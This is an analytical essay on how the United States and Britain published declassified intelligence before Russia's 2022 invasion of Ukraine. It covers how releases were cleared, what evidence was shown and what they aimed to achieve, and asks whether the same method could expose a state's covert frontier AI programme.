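# Publishing Secret Intelligence Before Russia's 2022 Invasion of Ukraine, and Whether It Could Work Against a Covert AI Programme

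## What is strategic declassification, and why apply it to AI?

Strategic declassification is the authorised release of secret intelligence to influence foreign governments, publics or an adversary. The United States and Britain used it heavily in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 3 December 2021, for example, The Washington Post, citing officials and an American intelligence document, reported that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops, as soon as early 2022. An anonymous Biden administration official said the force would be twice the size of the one Russia had assembled near the border that spring, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2021), a digest of security news.

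The document included a map showing Russian forces gathering in four places. The Washington Examiner's *US intelligence warns of Russia planning massive military offensive against Ukraine* (2021) puts the number of troops then near the border at 70,000, while DW's *US claims Russia planning Ukraine offensive* (2021) puts it at 94,000, but both give the same forecast of 175,000. According to CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with 175,000 troops*, the troops already there could not have invaded on their own because they lacked support units, which reservists would have to supply.

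So the story contained two sorts of claim. The troops and tanks were evidence of capability, which is what an actor is able to do. The planned offensive was a claim about intent, which is what an actor has decided to do. Evidence of capability, such as a satellite photograph of a tank park, need not show intent. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary that the British defence institute published as the invasion began, said the build-up was undeniable but Russia's intentions were masked. Until the last days before the invasion, an observer could still read the troops as a bluff.

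### How a secret becomes publishable

Governments classify information when they judge that disclosing it would harm national security, and restrict it to people with clearance. Often the fact itself is less sensitive than how an agency learned it, which intelligence officers call "sources and methods". When advisers briefed President Joe Biden on Russia's plans in mid-October 2021, they drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite imagery, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College.

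A release can expose sources and methods even when it does not mention them. If an agency publishes a remark that a president made to three advisers, his security service has three people to question. Jones points out that every declassified report identifies some person or organisation that the United States is secretly watching, and so helps that target fix the weakness in its security. Seto (2022), in *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that a target who merely suspects surveillance may hunt for moles or change its encryption. A human source who is exposed may be killed. Scholars call the choice between the effect of publishing and the safety of future collection the "disclosure dilemma".

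The usual way to ease the dilemma is downgrading, which means rewriting or reclassifying intelligence at a lower level of secrecy so that allies or the public can see it. For example, an analyst takes a report based on an intercept, removes the intercept and anything that would let a reader infer it, and keeps the judgement. Seto stresses that Washington and London generally published finished analysis of this kind about Ukraine. The supporting detail varied considerably between releases. The 3 December material included commercial satellite images, which anyone can buy, so they revealed nothing about what American spy satellites can see.

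When an agency downgrades intelligence, the more thoroughly it protects its sources, the less evidence outsiders have for judging whether its conclusion is right.

### Disclosures, leaks, briefings and open sources

A disclosure is authorised when someone with the power to release the material decides to do so. A leak is a release without that permission, by an official acting alone or against orders. American law gives the director of national intelligence oversight of intelligence relations with foreign governments, but over Ukraine most senior officials thought the decision to share belonged to the president. According to Jones, Biden became the person who decided what the public would see.

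An authorised disclosure and a leak can look identical from outside. The document behind the 3 December story was unclassified, and an administration official helped the Post to explain it. Yet *Russia planning Ukraine offensive with up to 175,000 troops* reports that the Pentagon told the news agency AFP it would not comment on intelligence matters, while saying it was "deeply concerned" by evidence of Russian plans. Seto's text describes the same material as provided by US intelligence, but his table lists it as leaked. For 23 February 2022, the table lists the US government as the leaker. The unclassified marking and the official's help suggest that the administration wanted the December story out, though no official was named. Governments like this arrangement because it lets them publish a claim while keeping some distance from it.

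Private sharing with allies differs from both because the public sees nothing. At the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October 2021, five weeks before the Post's story, Biden gave the French, German, Italian and British leaders some details of the American intelligence. This is an example of intelligence diplomacy, which means sharing intelligence, privately or publicly, to win other states' support for a policy. Seto uses the term only for private sharing, and one of his precedents is the international response to Russia's use of a chemical weapon in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Governments can reveal more in private than in public. Seto calls the published part of the Ukraine intelligence the tip of an iceberg, and believes the allies saw much more.

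Reports based on open sources reveal no secret intelligence. They draw on commercial satellite images, videos posted online and public records, which sceptics can check for themselves. Much of the world knew about the Russian build-up this way, regardless of what the agencies released. When a secret claim overlaps with an open one, outsiders can check part of the secret claim, which helps them somewhat in judging the rest.

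Governments also publish intelligence for different purposes. Prebuttal means publishing an adversary's expected false story before the adversary tells it. In January 2022 the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, told the public to watch for fake videos and false accusations about chemical weapons, so that anyone who later saw such a video would already have a reason to doubt it. Coercive disclosure means publishing intelligence to pressure an adversary or force it to change its plans. Seto describes how exposing an operation that depends on secrecy can delay it, by making its planners move people and equipment and take new precautions. A single release may serve several of these purposes, and it can succeed with one audience while failing with another.

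### The same method against a hidden AI programme

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers need compute, or processing power, to train and run these systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that this makes advanced chips central to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. The United States restricts China's access to these chips.

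A covert frontier AI programme is a state-run or state-backed effort to build frontier AI in which the state hides the effort's existence, scale or purpose. The term applies whether or not an agreement forbids the programme. A government could announce a research centre but conceal how many chips it holds, or show visitors the chips but conceal that the army will use the model. Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, sometimes without its owner's permission, is a separate matter, because a laboratory can do it openly and a state can run a covert programme without it.

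Can a government that knows of such a programme make others believe it? If it can, will they then act?

So far as the public record shows, no government has yet exposed a hidden foreign frontier AI programme in this way. The questions matter because states have only begun to discuss an international body that could verify what others are building. Until one exists, the evidence would have to come from an intelligence service, a journalist or somebody inside the programme, and an intelligence service would face the same dilemma over its sources that the Americans faced in 2021. It is uncertain whether their solution would work elsewhere. Seto warned against assuming it would be useful in other conflicts, because it had relied on eight years of cooperation among NATO states and their partners. Jones expects the United States to keep using public disclosure, but not routinely.

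### Broken agreements, broken promises and plain secrecy

A covert programme might break an agreement, break a public promise or break nothing at all, and an accuser's task changes accordingly.

If states had signed a binding limit on frontier AI, such as a cap on the compute anyone may use to train one model, an accuser could compare the evidence with its terms. NATO governments could do this in 2018 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. Sharing intelligence behind closed doors helped the allies agree that Russia had violated it.

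As of late November 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI development exists. The most ambitious proposal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September. It calls for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It does not create that institution or set the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders back the call, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the signatories did not openly propose a slowdown.

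Progress on narrower subjects has been no faster. On 21 November, UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended with an agreement to continue for two more years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the participants did not commit to binding rules. A Californian act in force since January 2026 does require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new American requirements. But this is one state's law for companies, and it gives foreign governments no agreement to invoke.

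Public promises are easier to find. Breaking one violates no treaty, but a disclosure could still show that a government acted in bad faith. On 9 November 2026 nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards and to independent evaluation. Developers also promise to build in ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. A government that signed and then let a state-backed laboratory train a frontier model without any outside evaluation would break that commitment. Building the model in secret would not by itself be a breach, since the declaration doesn't cap development or require governments to declare their own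 projects. The declaration is also non-binding, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a law professor who expects such statements to fail unless regulators follow them up. The governments of the United States and China have not signed it, and neither have Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

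Washington and Beijing have made looser promises to each other. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)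 found no details of what they would be. It would be hard to catch either side breaking such loose commitments.

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes the declaration as being about protecting sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains. It therefore does little to stop a signatory from building too much. At home, the White House and leading AI companies have published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as voluntary.

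The remaining case is a programme that is secret but breaks no rule. Most hidden frontier projects would fall into this category today, above all in the United States or China. Armies routinely keep much of their research secret, so an accused government could admit the programme and reply that it had broken no rule and that its accusers have secret laboratories too. The Biden administration did not face that reply over Ukraine. Because the UN Charter forbids one state to invade another, American officials had to convince their allies that an attack was coming, but not that it would be wrong. Against a programme that is merely secret, an accuser would have to show that it exists and then persuade other governments that they have grounds to object.

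## What did the United States and Britain release before the invasion, and how?

The campaign began in private in October 2021, when General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Biden to expect a Russian attack on several fronts that winter, when frozen ground would suit tanks. According to Jones, Biden's advisers said that two forces from the north would seize Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence would eliminate President Volodymyr Zelensky and install a government friendly to Moscow. A third force would drive west from Russia to the Dnieper river, and a fourth would advance from Crimea. Much of what Washington and London published over the next four months described parts of this plan.

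### Private warnings first

Biden gave four allied leaders only some of the details at the G20 summit in Rome, and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, was the only one of them who found an invasion plausible. At about the same time, the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent memos to Kyiv with their new assessments, according to the Taipei Times, whose account draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, many of them unnamed. On 2 November the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, privately told Zelensky at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that there were strong signs of a large-scale invasion.

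Biden also sent his CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow in early November. Putin was isolating at his Black Sea residence, so they spoke by secure telephone. Burns said that Washington believed Russia was preparing to invade, and warned of the consequences. Putin complained in turn about an American warship in the Black Sea, among other things. Officials had to downgrade intelligence even for this call. Eric Green, then the White House's senior director for Russia, said in *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) that the aim was to show Putin that he had lost the element of surprise without showing him how. Washington did not hide the trip. The BBC article *Ukraine* quotes an unnamed official who believed that some Russian officials first heard from Burns that their own country might seriously intend to attack.

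In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, went to Brussels to brief the 30 ambassadors of NATO's governing council. The material was still classified, but her staff had downgraded it so that the whole council could hear it. She also addressed the heads of the allies' intelligence services, with support from Richard Moore, the chief of MI6. Many allies doubted the conclusion and asked for more proof. They received some, though seldom the raw intelligence. Biden then told his team to share as much as possible with allies and suggested making some of it public. From then on, private briefings and public releases came close together. One European official told the Taipei Times of receiving classified American briefings and, a few hours later, reading the same information in The New York Times.

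Ukrainian officials went public before the Americans did. On 20 November the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said Russia would attack in January or February, and that the American estimate of the timing was almost the same. Seto notes that Ukraine's defence ministry also published an analysis of the Russian build-up and the likely invasion routes that month.

### The public releases

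The table begins with Seto's list of releases and adds Blinken's speech to the UN Security Council and Biden's statement of 18 February.

| Date | Who spoke | Claim | Evidence shown | Later borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Unnamed US officials, through The Washington Post | Russia is planning an offensive on several fronts, with up to 175,000 troops, as soon as early 2022 | Unclassified document with a map and commercial satellite images | Yes: Russia attacked on several fronts in February |
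| 14 January 2022 | John Kirby, Pentagon spokesman, and an unnamed official | Russia has operatives in place to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine and blame Ukraine | None | Partly: a suspicious explosion followed, but nobody has publicly tied it to these operatives |
| 22 January | Liz Truss, British foreign secretary | Russia is looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv and is considering Yevhen Murayev | None | Partly: Russia tried to topple the government; Murayev's role is unconfirmed |
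| 28 January | Unnamed US officials | Russia is sending blood and other medical supplies to its troops near the border | None | Consistent with the invasion |
| 3 February | Ned Price, State Department spokesman | Russia may film a fake Ukrainian attack, using actors and corpses | None | Unconfirmed |
| 13 February | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | Russia could invade before the Beijing Olympics end on 20 February | None | Russia invaded four days after the Games ended |
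| 16–17 February | US, British and NATO officials, some unnamed | Russia is not withdrawing troops, as it says it is | Official statements | Yes |
| 17 February | Blinken, at the UN Security Council | Russia will manufacture a pretext and attack within days, with Kyiv among its targets | A spoken account | Yes |
| 18 February | Biden | He is "convinced" that Putin has decided to invade | None | Yes |
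| 23 February | Unnamed US officials | Russia will launch a full-scale attack within 48 hours | None | Yes: it came the next morning |

Only the first release came with a document that outsiders could examine. Calabresi's account of how officials assembled it leaves little doubt that the White House authorised the Washington Post story. A group led by Sullivan and his deputy, Jon Finer, decided to declassify evidence that Russian troops were massing. They looked for commercial satellite photographs that showed the same build-up as the images from American spy satellites, and added news reports and some details from Biden's October briefing. Once the intelligence agencies had cleared the package, the group gave it to Shane Harris, a reporter at the Post. Jones calls the release a trial run. *Operation Overshare* (2022), a critical essay in Harper's, complains that officials simply handed journalists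 the document, when reporters can spend years getting old military files from the archives. The forecast of 175,000 troops assumed that Russia would deploy 100 battalion tactical groups, which are mixed units with their own tanks and artillery. About 50 were already there.

In January the releases shifted from troops to plots, which satellites cannot photograph. On 14 January the Americans claimed that Russia was planning a "false flag" operation, in which one side stages an attack and makes it look like the other's work. Kirby also said that Russians were already inventing Ukrainian provocations in state and social media, which others could check because the posts were public. An American official said the operation would take place between mid-January and mid-February, and that an invasion might follow several weeks later. On 18 February an explosion hit the separatist-held region of Donetsk,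 and local leaders asked Moscow to intervene. Calabresi treats this as the false flag that the Americans had predicted, but he offers no evidence of who set off the explosion.

Two days before the British statement on Murayev, the United States said Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government. It named four people, including two sitting members of parliament. Britain went further by naming a possible leader.

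The press release from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022), has a more dramatic title than its text supports. The ministry wrote that Russia was "looking to" install a leader "as it considers whether to invade and occupy Ukraine", and described Murayev only as a potential candidate. It also named four other former Ukrainian politicians, but said only that Russian intelligence kept up links with them and that some were in touch with officers planning an attack. DW nevertheless reported that Russian intelligence had contacted several former politicians "for the role". The ministry declined to give DW any evidence. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *UK accuses Russia of planning to install pro-Kremlin leader in Ukraine*, American officials supported the charge and Russia denied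 it.

Murayev was an odd choice. He had little public profile, and Euromaidan Press' *UK warns of Russian plan for coup in Ukraine* notes that he was under Russian sanctions. The invasion bore out the general claim, since Russian forces did try to take Kyiv and replace the government, but it did not show that Moscow had chosen Murayev. That was the most specific part of the British statement, and it remains the least certain.

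The January report about blood supplies was a better clue to Russia's plans, because armies rarely need large stocks of blood for transfusion unless they expect casualties. Jones adds that Russia was building field hospitals, temporary structures and roads near the border. In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) ask why anyone would mobilise field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition on such a scale for a bluff. Readers still had to infer Russia's intent from its capability, but these preparations were much stronger evidence than the number of tanks. The report about blood came from unnamed officials, and readers had to trust them that the blood was there.

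On 3 February Ned Price described a Russian plan for a propaganda film with staged explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. Jones adds that Russia had prepared Ukrainian equipment and Turkish-made drones, of a kind Ukraine used, as props. Britain said its own analysis supported the claim. WHYY's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* quotes Price calling the video "one possible option" for Russia. He said he didn't know whether Moscow would use it, and when a reporter pressed him for proof, he offered only his own statement. In the State Department (2022) transcript he also argues that if Russia did not make the video, that would not mean it had never planned to.

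He was right, but this also meant that hardly anything could have proved the claim wrong. If the film appeared, the Americans had predicted it, and if it did not, they could say they had prevented it. Several of the releases had this weakness, because officials hoped to stop what they predicted.

The February releases were mostly about when the attack would come, and their record is less impressive. On 10 February the intelligence agencies told the White House that the attack would probably come around the 16th or 17th. The next day Sullivan urged Americans to leave Ukraine and said an invasion could come any day. No attack came on either date, and the agencies then concluded that Putin had ordered it for about the 22nd. It began on the 24th. American officials attribute part of the delay to their publicity. Dylan and Maguire report another explanation from the time, that Putin did not want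 to distract from the Olympics hosted by his ally Xi Jinping. Journalists also heard of a Western intelligence report that China had asked Russia to wait until the Games were over.

When Russia said in mid-February that it was pulling troops back, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said he saw no "de-escalation on the ground". Unnamed American officials told reporters that Russia had added perhaps 7,000 troops. On 17 February Blinken spoke at the UN Security Council, where he acknowledged that some people doubted American intelligence because earlier claims had turned out to be wrong. He said he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext, then launch missile strikes and advance on Ukrainian cities.

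The next day Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, blamed Russian military intelligence for recent cyberattacks on Ukrainian banks, and gave more detail than most of her colleagues had. She said American analysts had technical information linking the agency to heavy traffic sent to Ukrainian internet addresses, and that Ukraine and European partners had received the underlying intelligence.

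Later that day, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Earlier statements had described plans and options. The British government had written that Russia was still considering whether to invade, and Price had listed the film among several possibilities. Biden's remark was therefore the clearest public claim about Putin's intent that any American had made, and he offered no evidence for it. The Taipei Times reports that in December American and British officials knew roughly what the war plan looked like but had no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. Burns had told Biden in November that he expected an invasion, though the newspaper describes this as a gut feeling.

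### Who cleared a release

Biden decided that there would be releases, but he did not draft or vet each one. Jones describes the procedure in the winter of 2021–22 as simple. A team drawn from several departments submitted classified information that it wanted to share with other governments or the public, usually because publication might spoil a Russian plan or a piece of propaganda. Experts in the intelligence agencies then told the team what it could use, and they would not reveal how they had learned it. Calabresi gives a fuller account, although it partly describes the system as it stood by early 2024:

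1. An official proposes a release. Before the invasion most requests came from Biden, Sullivan and the White House, as emails on a classified network.
2. Sullivan decides whether to pursue it. According to Kirby and other officials, he approves about two-thirds of the proposals.
3. Intelligence staff at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, edit the text to obscure its sources. They send it to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the 18 American intelligence agencies.
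4. That office, where fewer than ten people handle such work, negotiates the wording with the agency that produced the intelligence. Haines said that officials from different agencies could comment on a text before anyone released it.
5. The agencies accept the wording, change it or refuse. Some requests go up to the head of an agency, such as Burns at the CIA.
6. A spokesperson or a chosen journalist receives the cleared text.

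The NSC also required that any requested release serve a strategic aim, such as strengthening NATO, and rest on a judgement in which the agencies had high confidence. Low- and medium-confidence judgements had proved false in Iraq. The White House learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics, because whole reports were harder to clear. Later the Office of the Director of National Intelligence introduced a form that recorded who wanted the information, where it came from, the cleared wording and why it should be public.

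Sullivan told Calabresi that intelligence professionals make the final decision on what to release, whereas Jones thinks Biden became the chief official deciding this. Both can be true, because Biden set the policy and pushed reluctant agencies to cooperate, but the agencies could block a particular sentence. This veto depended on Biden's willingness to respect it, since American presidents can declassify information over an agency's objection.

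Such requests usually took weeks, but the agencies could clear them much faster in an emergency. On the evening of 22 February, senior officials meeting at the White House and the State Department learned that the invasion was about to begin. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still in the State Department building after seeing Blinken. Two officials left their meeting to write something Kuleba could be shown. One of them, Brett Holmgren, got it cleared in 15 minutes and took it to him. Kuleba later said it covered which Russian units would attack, what they would attack and in what order. Nothing published that winter was nearly as detailed.

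The British began with a formal assessment. Reports from MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, went to the Joint Intelligence Committee, which weighs secret and open evidence for ministers. Late in 2021 the committee judged an invasion "highly likely". The BBC traces this strict process to 2003, when the government improvised its public case for war in Iraq from intelligence that proved wrong. Dylan and Maguire note that British releases often, though not always, used standard terms of probability from a scale that analysts across the government share. Britain used none of these terms in its press release on Murayev, saying only that it had "information that indicates" the plan.

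### What the evidence was

People who saw the intelligence have described it in general terms and disagree on some of it. Haines rejected the idea that the Americans had simply found the Russian plans. According to the Taipei Times, the most obvious sign was the movement of tens of thousands of troops. The Americans and British had also intercepted Russian military communications. None of the messages mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that made little sense unless Russia was preparing one. Other reports showed that pro-Russian groups were laying groundwork inside Ukraine and that Russia was setting up a programme to enlarge its reserves. By January the Americans knew of a plan to land airborne troops at Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and of lists of Ukrainians Russia meant to detain or kill.

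Two of the newspaper's sources thought the best material came from intercepts of the Russian general staff's Main Operations Directorate, which drafts war plans. The directorate is a small, closed unit, so anyone intercepting its communications could have seen plans that most commanders had not. That secrecy may also help to explain why Russian units near the border did not seem to know what they were there for, and why Moscow had not passed its plans down to the field commanders who would have to carry them out. This puzzled American analysts, because an army about to invade would normally brief its officers.

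Accounts differ on whether the intelligence came partly from human sources. Jones lists them among the material behind Biden's October briefing, and Seto cites a BBC report that a Western agency had a source with access to planning in the Kremlin's inner circle by the summer of 2021. The journalist Bob Woodward also wrote of a human source in the Kremlin. But one person who saw the evidence told the Taipei Times that no human source was apparent, and the newspaper thinks informants probably confirmed details that satellites and intercepts had already supplied. Officials have good reason to keep this vague, and some may not have known, because an agency shows each person it briefs only the version cleared for them.

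The United States depended on Ukraine for some of its intelligence. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the CIA helped rebuild Ukraine's military intelligence and constructed 12 secret bases near the Russian border. Officers there intercepted Russian communications and relayed them to American analysts. American and allied aircraft also watched Russian forces from over Poland, Romania and the Black Sea. This access took years to build and gave Washington far more intelligence to choose from when it decided to publish.

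The intelligence was less accurate about how well Russia would fight. American and British agencies expected Russian forces to reach or take Kyiv quickly, partly because they relied on Russia's own reports of its strength. One American intelligence official told the Taipei Times they had no Russian general to tell them those reports were dishonest.

Many of the people who describe the campaign also ran it or spoke for it, including Haines, Burns, Sullivan and Kirby. Their accounts recur in Jones, Calabresi and the Taipei Times, so agreement among these sources is weaker confirmation than it appears. The main exception is the troop movements, which outsiders could see for themselves.

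### What outsiders could check

Commercial satellites let outsiders check such claims. When a government said that Russian armour had gathered at a particular training ground, a newspaper or research institute could buy a recent photograph of the site and compare it with an older one to look for new vehicles, tents and tracks. The BBC illustrated its article with a satellite image of Luninets airfield in Belarus during the build-up. Videos that local people posted online could add the date and direction of a convoy. Jones says the Biden administration counted on open sources to support its claims and make them more credible.

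Commercial pictures also let the government avoid the risk of revealing how much American satellites could see. Dylan and Maguire recall that President Trump once caused alarm by revealing this when he released an unusually sharp image of a site in Iran.

Dylan and Maguire distinguish raw intelligence, such as a photograph or a recorded call, from finished intelligence, which is an analyst's report, and from public statements based on such reports. They find that most of the releases were statements with the sensitive detail removed, apart from satellite images and private briefings for trusted journalists. People could check the troops on satellite images but had no way to test a claim about a plot.

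Unnamed intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that Russia did little to hide its troops. After its spring 2021 exercises, Russia left some soldiers and equipment near the border, which made a second build-up quicker. Etienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, later said that his government had the same information about the soldiers at the border as the Americans did, but the two governments disagreed about what Putin intended.

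## Why did they break with secrecy, and what did they risk?

Anyone could buy a satellite photograph of the Russian troops, so Washington and London gave away little by confirming that they were there. Publishing what the two governments knew about Putin's plans was riskier. In February 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported "consternation" about the releases in British and American intelligence circles, according to The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication. Jones writes that Biden and his advisers recognised the risks but believed the benefits were greater.

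### What officials hoped to gain

Several of these advisers, including Sullivan, had worked for President Barack Obama in 2014, when Russia took Crimea. Russian soldiers in masks and unmarked uniforms, known as "little green men", occupied the peninsula while Moscow denied they were its troops. The disguise muddled the Western response. Biden saw the aftermath up close because Obama made him the main American contact for the new Ukrainian government.

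Sullivan and his colleagues concluded that next time they should publish their account before Russia gave its own. Harrington (2022) explains in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* that once Russia has acted and offered a version of events, anyone who tries to correct it is at a disadvantage. In the autumn of 2021 the Americans had months of warning, so they could speak first.

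Confusion was only part of the problem in 2014, though. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, points out that many reports at the time identified the soldiers as Russian or Russian-backed, and he blames an unwillingness to act as well as the disguise. Earlier disclosure can clear up confusion, but a government that knows the facts may still prefer to do nothing.

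The administration also wanted to deny Russia a false pretext for war, because it expected Moscow to present the invasion as a just response to Ukrainian violence. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, predicted to The Cipher Brief that people who had been warned would be suspicious of any staged attack. Russian planners would then have to go ahead with a deception that many people would recognise or spend time inventing another. The timing also mattered because Russia's lower house of parliament was about to consider recognising the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent when Price described the planned propaganda film on 3 February. Footage of murdered Russian speakers would have strengthened the case for recognition.

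Huminski notes that this reasoning assumes Russia needed any provocation and meant it mainly for the West. If Putin cared more about Russians who watch state television, a State Department briefing would hardly have reached them.

Officials wanted allies to start planning even if they doubted that Russia would attack. After about a month of briefings in late 2021, the Americans and the unconvinced allies agreed to disagree about the intelligence and to begin planning in case it was right. Washington then had less to prove, because a minister who put the chance of invasion at one in five could still accept that wasting some weeks on planning would be better than another Crimea. At home, the White House set up a "tiger team" of experts from several agencies, who wrote playbooks for how the United States might respond to an invasion over two weeks. The team's scenarios ranged from a show of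 force to the occupation of most of Ukraine, and it also considered refugees, cyberattacks and cuts in Russian gas. Publication put extra pressure on allied governments to do similar work, since ministers find it harder to ignore a warning that journalists have read than a classified briefing. Sharing what it knew also let Washington reassure NATO's eastern members that it understood the threat to them. On 2 February Biden approved sending about 2,000 more troops to Germany and Poland, while the Pentagon moved another 1,000 from Germany to Romania.

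Sanctions needed public support because they would hurt the countries imposing them. Europe relied on Russian oil and gas, Germany was changing its chancellor, President Emmanuel Macron of France was facing an election, and high energy costs were already squeezing Britain. According to Jones, Putin was betting that these domestic troubles would stop the allies from punishing him, and Russia had built up financial reserves to endure whatever they did. If voters knew before the attack that Russia had planned it, their governments would spend less time afterwards arguing about who was to blame. *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public*, by Dylan and Maguire, lists justifying sanctions and military aid among the purposes of the disclosures, both before the invasion and during the war.

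Eric Green, the White House's senior director for Russia, gave Calabresi two more reasons. He thought the government had a duty to tell the public about something so momentous, and that its position would be untenable if people later found out it had known and kept quiet.

Finally, officials hoped to deter Putin by showing him that they were watching. An attacker who expects surprise may reconsider if he learns that his enemy knows the plan and has time to prepare. Burns took this message to Moscow in November 2021 and warned of the consequences of an invasion. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that he had occasionally given the Russians similar messages based on declassified intelligence. They never admitted he was right, but he came to believe that the messages sometimes changed or slowed what they were doing.

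Accounts differ on how much weight officials put on deterrence. Jones describes it as the main policy aim, and in mid-February 2022 Sullivan said the United States was releasing intelligence "to stop a war". Huminski, writing after the invasion, ranks deterrence below persuading allies and considers it naive to have expected disclosure to change Putin's mind. Some later accounts may give deterrence less weight partly because it failed.

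### How publication puts pressure on an adversary

Scholars had studied this use of intelligence before the Ukraine crisis. Riemer and Sobelman, who had both served in Israeli military intelligence, described in *Coercive Disclosure* (2019) how Israel published secrets to pressure its enemies. They argue that a government can threaten an adversary with intelligence much as it can with armed force or economic sanctions.

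A government can make an implicit threat by publishing an adversary's plan, which shows the adversary that the government knows about it. Riemer and Sobelman call this an "informational threat". The adversary must then wonder what else the government knows and what it will do next. If the government has often struck first, the adversary may read the publication as notice of an attack. The government can also publish its material a little at a time, so that the adversary loses another secret each time it refuses to change course.

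A public warning may also lead an adversary's own citizens and other governments to ask questions, whereas the adversary can defy a private one without embarrassment. Armed groups that depend on secrecy have even more to lose, because exposure leaves them open to attack and can make their members distrust one another.

Riemer and Sobelman's main case is Israel's campaign against a project to make precision-guided missiles in Lebanon for Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group. In 2017 the head of Israeli military intelligence said publicly that Iran was trying to set up production there. Talk of an Israeli strike then caused a war scare, and that September the chief of staff said there was no precision capability in Lebanon that threatened Israel's strategic assets. By early 2018 the project was in the news again. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN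 General Assembly a map of Beirut marked with three secret sites where, he said, Hezbollah was converting inaccurate rockets into guided missiles.

Hezbollah evacuated the sites within days and had to find new ones, according to a senior official in Israeli military intelligence. He had an interest in making the campaign look successful, but Riemer and Sobelman claim little more for it than he did. It briefly disrupted the work, and then Hezbollah carried on. Israel had little success in getting other countries to press Iran and Hezbollah to stop. It kept publishing new details and turned to the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, to put pressure on the Lebanese government.

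Israel avoided military strikes in Lebanon because it expected Hezbollah to retaliate severely. In Syria, it had bombed military targets regularly since 2013 and combined those attacks with disclosures. In March 2019 the Israeli army published "The Golan File", which showed the faces of men organising a Hezbollah network near the Israeli border, along with maps and surveillance footage of their activities. It did this partly to show the commanders that Israel could attack them. Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often not enough by itself and works better alongside credible threats and military force.

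In a later journal article, Riemer and Sobelman write that disclosure can fail or only partly succeed against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. They compare the Lebanese case with Turkey's campaign against Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. Turkish intelligence gave other services a transcript of the killing but had not published the recording when the article appeared. Riemer has written separately that the method is no "silver bullet", though it can help a state change foreign calculations before open war begins.

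Publishing intelligence can also harm the state that does it. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, studied Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists working on Egypt's missile programme. They found that such campaigns can fall short, have unintended effects, or do political and diplomatic damage to the state that runs them.

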